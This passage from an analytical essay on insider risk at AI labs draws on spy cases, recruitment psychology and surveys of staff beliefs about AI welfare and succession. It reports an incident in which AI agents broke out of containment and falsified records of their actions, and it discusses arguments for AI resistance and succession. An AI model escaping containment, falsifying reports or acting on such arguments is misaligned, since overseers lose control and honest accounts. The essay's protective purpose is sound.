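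Prosecutors have not said publicly which secrets Rocha gave Cuba, and it remains unclear whether he approached the Cubans or they approached him. The Associated Press reported after his arrest that a former CIA officer had passed on a defector's warning about him in 2006, but that people had taken it for a smear. His public politics must have made it easier to believe that the warning was a smear. A survey of employees' opinions would presumably have put Rocha among those least likely to help Cuba.

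Laatsch's case is the most recent and moved much faster. He joined the DIA in 2019 and worked in its Insider Threat Division, which monitors the agency's systems for employees misusing their access. In March 2025, two months after a new administration took office, he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer classified information, writing that he did not share the administration's values. The FBI acted on a tip, according to *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia). From then on, Laatsch was writing to an FBI agent he believed was a foreign official.

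*Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Laatsch copied secret material onto a notepad at his desk over about three days. On 1 May he left a thumb drive of typed copies in a Virginia park. A week later he asked for citizenship in the other country because he did not expect life in the United States to improve. He said he was not opposed to other payment but did not need it. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, after he handed over more documents. None of the material reached a foreign government. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

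His job seems to have made him overconfident. ClearanceJobs quotes a message in which he wrote that colleagues could hardly open a case on him without his knowledge, because they would have to change his permissions "and I'd notice". He understood how his office looked for insiders, but that didn't help him work out who was answering his messages. A lab's security staff have similar knowledge, so someone outside their team needs to be able to investigate them.

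Rocha and Laatsch both trusted a stranger who claimed to serve a government they wanted to help. Recruiters call it a false-flag approach when they pretend to represent a cause the target already favours. In both cases the FBI used it to gather evidence, but an engineer approached by a supposed AI-rights group may have no better way than they did of checking who is behind it.

### Why many people judge Manning and Snowden differently

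In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to the website WikiLeaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists files about the agency's mass surveillance. Herbig lists both in the PERSEREC database under a category for leaks. Both acted from conviction and broke the rules that governed their access.

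Many people refuse to put Snowden and Manning beside Fuchs or Montes, mainly because Snowden and Manning informed the public. Voters, courts and legislators could then judge what the government had been doing. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the mass collection of Americans' phone records that Snowden had exposed, and Congress ended the programme that year. Montes gave her information to Cuba in secret, so it could not have led to a similar public debate. A military court convicted Manning on many charges but acquitted her of aiding the enemy, and President Obama later cut short her 35-year sentence.

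Critics answer that foreign governments read the news too, and that Manning and Snowden each took far more material than they needed to expose wrongdoing. That objection has some force, and at a lab, what an employee discloses matters as well as who receives it. Publishing a memo that shows managers hid a failed safety test informs the public about the company's conduct, and in some places the law would protect the disclosure. But an employee who publishes the model's weights gives the model to everyone, including people who want to misuse it.

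### What recurs across the cases

| Person | Was the belief there before the access? | Who made the first approach? | What led to discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Yes, by about ten years | Fuchs | Decoded Soviet messages |
| Hall | Left-wing politics, yes; fear of a monopoly, probably not | Hall and a friend | Decoded Soviet messages |
| Montes | Not before her first clearance, but before she joined the DIA | A fellow student working for Cuba | An old report that matched an FBI search |
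| Rocha | Yes, according to prosecutors | Unclear | An FBI undercover operation |
| Laatsch | Unclear | Laatsch | A tip to the FBI |

Payments left little evidence for investigators to find in most of these cases. Fuchs took small sums for expenses and once accepted £200 from a Soviet officer, but he gave half of it back because, according to Spartacus Educational, he could not have explained the sudden cash. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the Soviets pressed small payments on their spies to compromise them and make blackmail easier later. Laatsch's request for citizenship doesn't prove that his political complaint was false.

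Spies who acted on conviction were also often good at their jobs. Fuchs was among the best theorists in Bethe's division, Montes won awards, and Rocha became an ambassador. This is partly because people who do poor work rarely get access to the most valuable secrets. Montes also had a reason to excel, since each new responsibility gave her more to pass on. Managers who treat good performance as a sign of loyalty would have been wrong about all three.

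They also appealed to a duty above the rules. Fuchs cited the new world he thought the Soviet Union would build, Hall the need to prevent a dangerous monopoly, and Montes the defence of people she thought her own government was wronging. Most of these explanations date from after the person was exposed, but Rocha and Laatsch gave theirs beforehand, to people they believed were allies. Those earlier statements are better evidence of motive, though someone trying to impress a foreign service also has a reason to sound committed.

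The spies' personalities had much less in common. Montes avoided office parties, while Bethe said everybody liked Fuchs. Some hid their politics, and others shared them with colleagues who saw no cause for alarm. They also began spying in different ways. Fuchs and Hall went looking for a contact as soon as they had something to tell, whereas Montes began by accepting an offer of translation work that sounded harmless.

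### The colleagues who kept the secret

All five of these people are included here because they betrayed secrets or tried to. Their cases therefore show that someone can betray secrets because of a belief, but they cannot show that belief raises the risk of betrayal.

When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy tried to explain the atomic spies, it suggested that scientists such as Fuchs might want to make society as orderly as laboratory research. It also noted that the spies had little education in the liberal arts, but the same must have been true of hundreds of loyal physicists. Its portrait of the spies as shy bachelors with few friends did not fit Bruno Pontecorvo, a sociable married physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The committee reasoned better when it declined to conclude that physicists were more vulnerable to Communism, even though three of its four main subjects were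 physicists. Physicists understood the most important secrets, so Soviet intelligence concentrated on them.

Many people on the Manhattan Project shared the spies' politics or worries but, as far as anyone knows, kept its secrets. The philosopher David Hawkins, a former Communist Party member, was an aide to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and wrote the laboratory's official history. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, a physicist on the project, was also a former party member. Neither was ever charged with spying. Bethe recalled that scientists at Los Alamos discussed the international exchange of scientific information, and that Fuchs was neither prominent in urging it nor reluctant about it. Looking for a spy among the loudest supporters of openness would therefore have cast suspicion on the wrong people and missed Fuchs.

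Others acted on their worries without passing secrets to a foreign power. The physicist Niels Bohr, who feared a nuclear arms race, tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project in 1944, once it seemed clear that Germany would not build a bomb. In 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Most of the students and professors around Montes at her university agreed that American policy in Nicaragua was unjust, but very few are known to have worked for Cuba.

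These people show that belief was far from enough to make someone a spy, but not that it made no difference. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 300 people on the project had wide access, 30 of them sympathised with Communism, and 3 of those 30 spied. Nine out of ten sympathisers would have been loyal, but if none of the other 270 people spied, sympathy would still have been a strong predictor of spying.

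Historians don't know how many people with wide access were sympathisers, and the number of spies is uncertain too. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not include Hall among its known atomic spies in 1951, and as late as 1994 the Federation of American Scientists supposed that perhaps ten Western scientists remained undiscovered. Lists of cases also leave out anyone who would have spied if vetters had not kept them away from the secrets.

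## Tracing the steps from belief to betrayal

Most people who share a spy's convictions never act on them, so psychologists who study insiders look for what else leads someone to act. A widely used model, the critical path, treats a harmful act as the end of a sequence of predisposition, stress, worrying behaviour, and a poor response by the organisation. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Shaw and Sellers argue that the risk grows as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order. They don't list belief as a factor, but it can matter at several points in the sequence.

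### From predisposition to act

Predispositions are what a person brings to the job. Shaw and Sellers list medical or psychiatric conditions that affect judgement, trouble getting on with others, past rule-breaking, contact with people who have hostile or competing interests, and unusual travel. Contacts and travel are the most closely related to belief, because they may indicate divided loyalties. But Shaw and Sellers count any earlier contact with a group that could threaten the organisation, even contact through work. An AI lab that applied this literally might flag everyone who had contributed to an open-weights project or spoken at a conference on AI rights.

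Stressors are events in a person's private life, work or finances that take effort to adjust to, including welcome ones. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had by the time they handed over secrets.

An employee's beliefs partly determine which events they find stressful, and can turn an employer's decision into a grievance. When a lab retires an old model, most staff see routine engineering, but an employee who thinks the model has moral status may feel that the company has done something terrible. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases might feel much the same about a safety review that delays a medical model by six months.

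Worrying behaviour includes security violations, unreported foreign travel, financial misconduct and arguments with colleagues. In the 2010 study, 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for such behaviour. Including arguments is risky because a careless manager could record ordinary disagreement as a warning sign. An engineer who argues at every meeting that a model should keep its memory is disagreeing with a policy, but somebody should ask why if that engineer starts copying the model's logs to a personal laptop after losing the argument.

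The organisation can then make things worse by ignoring the problem or by overreacting. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's systems several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. A manager who mocks an employee's concern for a model could likewise give that employee a personal grievance on top of a moral objection.

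Dismissal doesn't necessarily end the danger. Shaw and Sellers cite research attributing more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical computer systems to dismissed employees. This suggests that a lab should remove someone's access before it tells them to leave, or at the same moment. The figure doesn't show that dismissal caused the sabotage, since employers tend to dismiss people who are already causing trouble.

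The act usually takes preparation, and other people often know about it. In research on attacks against financial firms, someone else, most often a co-worker, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, a later account of the theory, adds "crime scripts" that accompany the act.

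The sequence leaves out the moment when a person decides that the act is permissible, which may be when belief matters most. Two employees could be equally angry about a decision, but only one might have a reason to think breaking the rules is right.

### The cases behind the critical path

Shaw and Sellers began with known offenders and looked for what they had in common. This method makes ordinary facts look like clues. For example, they note that Ana Montes spent summers with her family in Puerto Rico, where her father supported independence. They also note that she spent a year of college in Madrid, and suggest Cuba may have recruited her there. Cuba recruited her later, through a fellow graduate student, and plenty of loyal people have studied in Madrid.

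The claim that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts" is not based on a comparison of offenders with harmless colleagues. Klaus Fuchs's colleagues thought he was pleasant and reliable, so they would have had trouble using this rule to identify him as a threat.

The comparison matters because most people with warning signs are harmless. Shaw and Sellers say that very few employees show every factor, and that even they can leave the path if circumstances improve or the organisation helps them. But Shaw and Sellers don't count how many leave, so nobody can use the stages to calculate the probability of betrayal. Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, reports 20 American espionage arrests across the two exceptional years of 1984 and 1985, and more than 1.2 million active top-secret clearances in 2015. If 1% of those clearance holders showed the full set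 of signs, over 12,000 people would fit the profile.

Shaw and Sellers call the science of judging security risks immature and say its ability to predict who will act is not well established. They offer the critical path mainly as a way to assess employees who have already drawn attention, though for a lab it is most useful as a list of moments when someone could help.

### How convicted spies justified themselves

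Project Slammer was a US government study of how spies think. According to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, interviewers questioned 45 convicted spies between 1985 and 1998, for an average of 14 hours each. They also spoke to 38 relatives, co-workers and others who knew the spies.

The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes how the men interviewed by then, most of them volunteers, saw themselves when they began spying. They thought they were special and deserved more than they had. They believed they had no easier option, others often did the same, and they were not bad people. Their choices seemed to narrow until espionage looked reasonable, and many saw it as a victimless crime.

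A conviction can make each of these thoughts easier to accept, though none of them requires an ideology. For example, an engineer who believes a model is suffering may see breaking the rules as the only option left if management has refused to act on that belief.

The men also took the weak security as a sign that the secrets couldn't be very important. An engineer at an AI lab could reason the same way after discovering that one command turns off a safeguard.

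Almost all the spies first thought of spying after gaining a position of trust, which fits Martin and Mercer's finding about when insiders turn. They often told someone close to them what they were doing. Some later wanted to stop or confess but didn't know how to approach the authorities without being punished, and even asking seemed too dangerous to them.

These accounts, like others that spies give after their arrest, may be too flattering. When MITRE wrote its summary, the study still lacked comparison data from people presumed loyal. Many office workers feel special and underpaid, so without that data the study can't show how much such feelings raise the risk.

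Wilder argues that espionage combines a troubled personality, a personal crisis, and an opportunity to pass on secrets. People in a crisis can become so fixed on escaping it that they stop thinking about long-term consequences. Most people with the same personality traits never commit a crime.

Wilder sets aside what she calls heroic spies, whose personalities and crises she considers different, which is a serious limit for anyone worried about sincere believers. In a companion article, *Why Spy Now?*, Wilder (2017) notes that intelligence officers learn to compare a source's noble self-image with what the source actually gains, including emotional rewards. That comparison is worth making for an engineer who claims to act for a model's sake but also gets attention or revenge. It can't settle whether the engineer is sincere, because someone can enjoy doing what they believe is right.

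In several cases, conviction and personal trouble are hard to separate. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, said he decided to help Israel after a memorial service for Marines killed in the 1983 Beirut bombing. At the time, he was also arguing with his supervisor about lateness and unfinished work, and falling behind on his rent. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, think that he started out of sympathy for Israel and was soon also attracted by the promise of $30,000 a year.

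Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, fits two explanations. Taylor and Snow classify him as ideological because he wanted to support South Africa's white government. Shaw and Sellers use him as an example of family tragedy, since he did most of his spying while his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother's sudden death. Politics could explain why he chose South Africa, and grief could explain why he spied mostly in those years.

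Jeffrey Carney, a US Air Force linguist in West Berlin, seems to have acquired much of his conviction after he began spying. Taylor and Snow count him as ideological too. But according to Wilder, he crossed into East Berlin in 1983 after a painful visit home, a humiliating setback at work and an evening when everyone he asked refused to go out with him. He wanted to defect, but the East Germans sent him back to spy, telling him he could work for peace without being a Communist. Carney later wrote that he "originally lacked the conviction" he had claimed but soon needed little encouragement, so anyone who looked only at his later views would wrongly conclude that the conviction came first.

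### What recruiters do with a belief

Recruiters have traditionally summarised motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. A recruiter can pay someone, appeal to their beliefs, blackmail them, or offer the recognition or revenge they want. Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), argues that the list leads officers to look for a single weakness and miss how motives combine. He proposes RASCLS instead, six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion.

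| Principle | How it works |
|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel obliged to return a favour, even a small one. |
| Authority | People defer to someone who seems to have status, expertise or a powerful organisation behind them. |
| Scarcity | An opportunity seems more valuable if it may soon disappear. |
| Commitment and consistency | People want their later actions to match what they have already said or done. |
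| Liking | People respond well to those who resemble them, share their interests or praise them. |
| Social proof | People who are unsure how to behave look at what others do. |

Consistency matters most for believers. Burkett recommends presenting recruitment as a brief chance to act on beliefs the person has already expressed, which combines consistency with scarcity. A recruiter may first ask for something trivial but not public, such as an internal telephone directory, and later use the person's agreement to justify larger requests.

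Burkett's most striking example comes from the Korean War. Chinese and North Korean interrogators got some American prisoners to admit that life in the United States wasn't perfect, then had them write the admission down, expand it and defend it. Some eventually confessed on film to dropping "germ bombs", and many believed for a time that they had committed war crimes. The prisoners were in enemy hands, so their case is weak evidence of how well the technique would work on an engineer who is free to walk away.

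Adapting an approach to someone's beliefs is also an old idea. Burkett reproduces advice from the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, which told recruiters to appeal to a priest on religious grounds and to let the other person make the first concrete suggestion. An employee who has written publicly about AI rights gives a recruiter an obvious topic and a statement to quote back. Honest advocates publish such opinions too, so publishing one is no sign that somebody has recruited its author.

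Much of the evidence for RASCLS comes from research on everyday persuasion. Burkett applies it to espionage cases but doesn't test whether officers who use it recruit more people. Recruiting believers also has a drawback. Taylor and Snow report that intelligence officers learn to introduce money early because a relationship based on ideology is less stable and not fully under their control. A believer may refuse an order that conflicts with the cause, or leave when the cause disappoints them, as Fuchs began to do.

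### Claiming the right cause

Intelligence services also recruit real spies with false-flag approaches like those the FBI made to Rocha and Laatsch. A glossary entry on Czechoslovak intelligence, *recruitment under a foreign flag*, describes officers and their collaborators posing as representatives of Western states, companies, banks and organisations that didn't exist. They had to match their language, documents and clothing to the story and make sure the target wasn't already in contact with the service they claimed to represent.

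Peace campaigns have also served as a false flag. SPYSCAPE's *False Flags*, a popular account, describes West German civil servants who thought they were giving documents to peace groups but were actually helping East Germany. It also quotes Jack Barsky, a former KGB agent, as saying that many right-wing radicals gave the Soviets information because they believed they were helping a Western ally such as Israel. Neither claim comes with a count, so these examples illustrate the method but don't show how often it worked.

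Sincere believers are vulnerable because they may never ask who they are really helping. An engineer who would refuse to help a foreign intelligence service might gladly help one posing as a charity that wants to protect AI systems. The recruiter only has to claim to share the engineer's cause convincingly, without changing the engineer's loyalties or defending an unpopular government. The more strongly the engineer cares about the cause, the more a request for help may feel like an obligation.

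Groups devoted to AI causes could be especially easy to impersonate. Many are small, new and online, and their members often use pseudonyms, so an unfamiliar organisation with a simple website doesn't look strange. AI may also make convincing impostors easier to create. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report on AI in espionage, discusses persuasive dialogue and digital personas as recruitment tools.

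The Czechoslovak officers' precaution suggests that employees are safer if they know people in the genuine movement, whom they can ask whether a group exists and who runs it. A lab that discourages staff from any contact with AI-rights or open-science groups would remove that check, and might leave curious employees talking only to strangers.

### An invented example: Lena and the discussion group

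Lena, an imaginary researcher at a frontier lab, joins an online group that discusses whether AI systems could have moral status. Another member, Tom, says he works for a small charity. He praises her posts, sends her papers and introduces her to people who agree with her. Lena doesn't need to report any of this to security, since friendly people with shared interests behave this way all the time. But it would help if she could have the same conversations with colleagues.

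Some months later, the lab announces that it will retire a model Lena has worked with for a year. She objects, and her manager says there's no time for philosophy. She stops raising the subject at work and discusses it only with Tom, who is always sympathetic. A colleague who notices her silence could invite her to lunch and ask how she is. Her manager could still explain the decision and tell her whether the lab will keep the weights.

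Wilder would probably recommend the same sort of help. She argues that employees who feel they belong are less likely to look for support from people who might exploit them. She also thinks intelligence agencies should keep internal forums where staff can criticise and dissent, and warns that online contacts, whether like-minded people or recruiters, can give someone with moral doubts a justification.

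Tom then asks which team made the decision. His charity wants to write to them before Friday, and he would rather Lena didn't mention this to anyone. She forwards an internal announcement that contains nothing dangerous and that hundreds of employees have already read. But Tom has now asked for non-public information, set a deadline and requested secrecy. Any one of these should prompt Lena to stop and ask someone at the lab for advice, and all three together are a clear warning.

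The following week he asks for the results of an unpublished test. Refusing would now feel inconsistent, and Lena may worry that asking for help would expose the earlier message. The spies in Project Slammer who wanted to stop faced a similar problem. She has a much easier way out if the lab has told staff in advance that admitting a small mistake early will normally lead to a conversation, not dismissal.

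Tom may be who he says he is, or he may work for a competitor or a foreign government. Lena can't tell which from how sincere he sounds. If she thinks the lab has broken the law, she can get independent legal advice and use a lawful reporting channel.

She might also confide in a friend at work, as the US sailor Jinchao Wei did. His case appears to have involved money, not ideology. A self-described naval enthusiast had contacted him on social media, and according to Court Watch's *Open to Work for America's Enemies*, Wei told another sailor that he thought he was being asked to commit espionage. He hadn't yet sold any secrets, but he later did.

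## Finding out what AI lab staff believe

To judge whether a belief makes lab staff riskier, we need to know how common it is among them. The evidence comes from a writer's private interviews, one company's survey of its own employees, surveys of AI researchers in general, and news reports that rely on unnamed sources. Some people who hold the beliefs have also explained them in public. Their reasoning matters because two people who hold the same belief for different reasons can disagree about controls.

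### Hour-long interviews with researchers

Jasmine Sun talked to researchers at frontier labs for about an hour each, off the record, about how they expected AI to affect the world. Some were friends, others acquaintances or strangers. Sun told 80,000 Hours that the more common view was that AI carries real risks but could end disease, make goods very cheap and free people from demeaning work. Sun thinks this vision sincerely inspires them. But the same people were often gloomy about the next few years. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, most had none, because they expected few jobs to be left.

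A researcher can be both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sun says it is "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers that AI has a 10% chance of killing everybody, yet they go on building it. Many of them think that somebody will create superintelligence whatever they do. On this view, if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so a worried researcher might as well stay, try to make the product safer, and earn enough to be secure afterwards.

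This fatalism could lead staff to oppose controls or to support them. A researcher who thinks this way may believe that a slow approval process helps competitors. But "at least I can make it safer" is a good reason to stay only if the lab is safer than its rivals, so the same researcher also has a reason to defend the lab's safeguards.

Sun calls a smaller group "successionist-lite": people who don't mind whether humans stay in control, or would prefer AIs to make most decisions. One man at a conference worried about what would happen "if the monkeys are still running the show", meaning humans. Another was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun considers both men influential but withholds their identities, so readers can't tell whether either works at a lab. She doesn't think the view is common inside the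 labs.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suspected much of this was posturing and edgy humour. Sun agreed that people exaggerate, but said such jokes let them express things they feel unable to say openly, and can affect behaviour. Her example was the "permanent underclass", a half-joking name for people who will have no economic power once AI does most work. Many young workers told Sun they had sought jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in it. A friend at Berkeley said about half of her PhD cohort had decided to graduate early to take such jobs.

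That is a good answer about the underclass joke, which led people to change careers, but a weaker one about successionism. Sun gives no example of someone who gave anything up, or broke any rule, because they wanted AI to replace humans. The man who called humans monkeys may mean it and still follow every security procedure at work. Sun also drew partly on her own social circle and on off-the-record conversations, which nobody else can check.

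### Surveys of expectations

Numbers on what staff expect AI to do are easier to find. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares a poll of Anthropic employees with a poll of US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. Most of these staff also think AI could by then handle at least four-fifths of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

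The two polls used different methods. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that 1,334 employees from all departments answered in August 2026 and that Anthropic did not weight their responses. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from a voluntary online panel, then weighted the answers to match the population. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff had no such option but could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated its poll in September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%. These differences are too small to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

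The share among all Anthropic staff may differ from 91%, because enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. If half the company had answered, for example, the share could be anywhere from about 46% to 96%, depending on what the other half thought.

High expectations also don't imply approval, since an employee who expects a Nobel-level AI by 2030 may be thrilled or horrified. In both polls, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The survey does suggest that staff, whether they hope for cures or fear a dangerous system, see more at stake in decisions about controls than outsiders do.

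Surveys of the wider field have asked more directly about hopes and fears. Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive than the US public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs, but that both groups worried about lax government oversight. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of them still put the chance of something as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. So, at least among researchers who answer surveys, those who believe in AI's benefits usually aren't indifferent to its dangers.

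### Surveys about machine consciousness

Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers in 2024 whether AI systems would ever have subjective experience, meaning that it would feel like something to be one. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that such systems already existed, a 25% chance that they would exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The researchers were divided over whether anyone should create these systems and what rights they should have, but most agreed that developers should already be putting safeguards in place against their risks.

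Dreksler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, many of whom work at universities. The responses also predate the strongest current models. The survey is better evidence that researchers can take machine consciousness seriously and still want safeguards than it is of how common that combination of views is among lab employees.

A lab could ask its own staff, but some might hesitate to answer honestly. Google dismissed Blake Lemoine in 2022, citing breaches of its confidentiality rules, after he publicly called LaMDA sentient. A lab could reassure staff by using a list experiment. Half the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "It would be fine if AI replaced humanity". If the second group's average is 0.1 higher, about 10% of staff agree with the sensitive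 statement, and nobody has had to admit to it.

The method is imprecise, though. In a survey of 1,000 employees whose answers typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the estimate could easily be wrong by 12 percentage points in either direction, so a view that 5% of staff hold would be impossible to tell from one that nobody holds. The method would be useless for a group as small as the one with access to the model weights.

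### The case for letting AI take over

Richard Sutton is one of the best-known advocates of succession. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial, error and reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single authority that could decide how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI, or humans enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed ordinary humans, and that people may choose to see these successors as their offspring and take pride in them. In a 2023 talk, he had urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

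The step from intelligence to power is the most doubtful, because controls exist to stop intelligent systems from gaining power. A brilliant system with no money, no network access and no permission to act alone has little power. Sutton could reply that competition will gradually weaken such restrictions, since no authority can impose them on everyone. An engineer could accept that forecast about many organisations over decades without having a reason to remove a particular restriction this week, but would have one if they believed it was wrong to keep a greater mind subordinate. "Successionist" can describe someone with either belief, so the label by itself is a poor guide to what a person will do.

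Most accounts of Larry Page's position come from people who disagree with it, such as Max Tegmark. Elon Musk has said that Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first. Tegmark and Musk may both remember the bluntest version of what they heard.

A public row in November 2026 is similarly weak evidence of what AI lab staff believe. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, covered the debate for Axios, which was over whether humans should willingly step aside. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the claim about his own views "absurd" and said that society should not trade self-determination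 for efficiency or security, but he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. He also said that AI must answer to democracy and accused rival chief executives of offering slogans, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Anthropic's competitors gain if it sounds dangerous, and Amodei had every reason to deny the charge whatever he thought, so the statements from both sides reveal little about what Anthropic's engineers believe.

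### Two arguments for AI rights

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give advanced AI systems some rights in order to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they consider an AI whose goals differ from ours and which the law lets humans switch off or retrain at any time. The AI then has a reason to attack first. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack even earlier, and both sides end up worse off than if they had left each other alone. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that they keep gaining from trade as long as they stay at peace with humans. The proposal doesn't depend on AI being conscious.

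A simple version of the calculation shows when it would work. Suppose trade is worth *v* to the AI each year, the AI values each year at a fraction *d* of the one before, and an attack would bring a single gain *A* but end all trade. Peace is the better choice for the AI if:

*v* / (1 − *d*) > *A*

With *v* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, peace is worth 100, so the AI would attack only for a larger prize. But a more capable AI could win more by attacking and need less of what humans can sell. So the inequality might hold for today's systems but fail for the ones people most want to restrain. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject legal personhood for AI outright, partly because they expect it to make humans lose control.

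An engineer convinced by Salib and Goldstein would still have no reason to disable a safeguard in secret. Their proposal needs courts and legislatures to enforce the bargain on both sides, and an AI that an engineer quietly released would gain power without being bound by any contract.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has written about what humans would owe an AI if it were a person, with a moral standing like ours. He argues that a person with self-respect doesn't always defer to others, and may resist them if they treat it badly enough. In his view, building AI persons who could never refuse or resist would create something like a class of willing slaves, even if they were delighted to serve. He doesn't claim that existing models are persons, and his conclusion applies only to AIs that are.

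This argument has different implications for controls before and after a system is trained. Before training starts, people who accept it can avoid the wrong by not building such a system, and Schwitzgebel has long advised developers not to create AI whose moral status is unclear. Once the system is running, that option is gone. An employee who urged caution earlier, still accepts the argument and now thinks the model is a person may feel obliged to loosen its restrictions.

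Three commenters, none of whom is known to work at a lab, argued over much the same point on the forum LessWrong, in response to *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk*. One said a fully aligned AI would care only about humans and would politely refuse moral consideration, like the cow in Douglas Adams's novel that wants to be eaten. Schwitzgebel would presumably object to creating such a being. Another proposed making AI safe first and compensating models afterwards for any harm, as a decent government compensates someone it has detained by mistake. A third would give current models some moral weight, at least as much as flies, and also wants an immediate international halt to developing more capable AI.

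The commenter who wants a halt also wrote that Anthropic's staff are "mostly 'captured' by Claude" and treat it as a precious child. This is an outsider's impression and gives no evidence about individual employees.

### Anthropic's policy and Suleyman's objections

Anthropic bases its official concern for its models on uncertainty. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, the company says it is unsure whether Claude has moral status, but calls the issue "live enough to warrant caution". If models might be able to suffer, modest precautions may be worthwhile. One such precaution was a "retirement interview" in February 2026, in which staff asked the model Claude Opus 3 about its preferences. Its answers included a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so staff set up a blog for it.

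These measures don't change the controls. A blog doesn't give a retired model access to anything, and under the same constitution Claude is meant to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other values. An Anthropic engineer who believes in model welfare can therefore act on that belief with the company's approval, which makes a secret act harder to justify. An official policy of caring about Claude could also have the opposite effect, by giving authority to anyone who claims that a restriction is hurting it.

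Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks Anthropic is making a serious mistake. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) describes AI models as "sequence completion engines, internally hollow", and says consciousness probably requires a living body. He argues that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that says Claude's moral status is uncertain, and that people then take Claude's expressions of uncertainty as a sign of an inner life. He also objects to Anthropic training Claude to act like a person with values and preferences.

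The point about circular evidence is strong, and it applies directly to lab staff. If training led a model to make statements about its feelings, an engineer can learn little from those statements about whether it has any. But this objection doesn't prove that the model feels nothing. The biological argument doesn't prove it either, and Suleyman is more cautious about that argument than in his headline claims, since he accepts that the science of consciousness isn't settled. Many philosophers think the right kind of information processing would be enough for consciousness.

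Suleyman's main worry is that it may be impossible to control a system that believes it is conscious and has rights. He illustrates this with an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly confined to its own container, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and falsified records of what they had done. He then asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unjustly imprisoned. In fact they escaped while trying to get a high score on a benchmark, so although the incident is good evidence that labs need stronger containment, it doesn't show that concern for model welfare weakens containment.

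His argument is also mainly about what training teaches a model, which is a separate danger from what employees believe. A lab could remove every mention of welfare from its training documents and still employ people who think its models suffer, or it could train a model to demand rights even if none of its employees believed that models suffer.

Battelle (2026), in *On Suleyman's Conjecture*, agrees with Suleyman but describes an opposing argument, also based on safety, that humans who deny rights to an intelligent AI may provoke a conflict they would lose. Hoel and Aguirre largely agree with Suleyman about current systems. They think these systems are unlikely to be conscious and that, even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, especially when many copies work as a swarm. They do not rule out artificial consciousness.

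Critics can also point out that Microsoft sells AI systems and would lose a great deal if those systems had rights. That is a reason to check Suleyman's arguments carefully, though Anthropic has commercial interests too, since some customers may prefer a model that seems to have a personality. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman said in November he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious.

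### Fear of unreleased models

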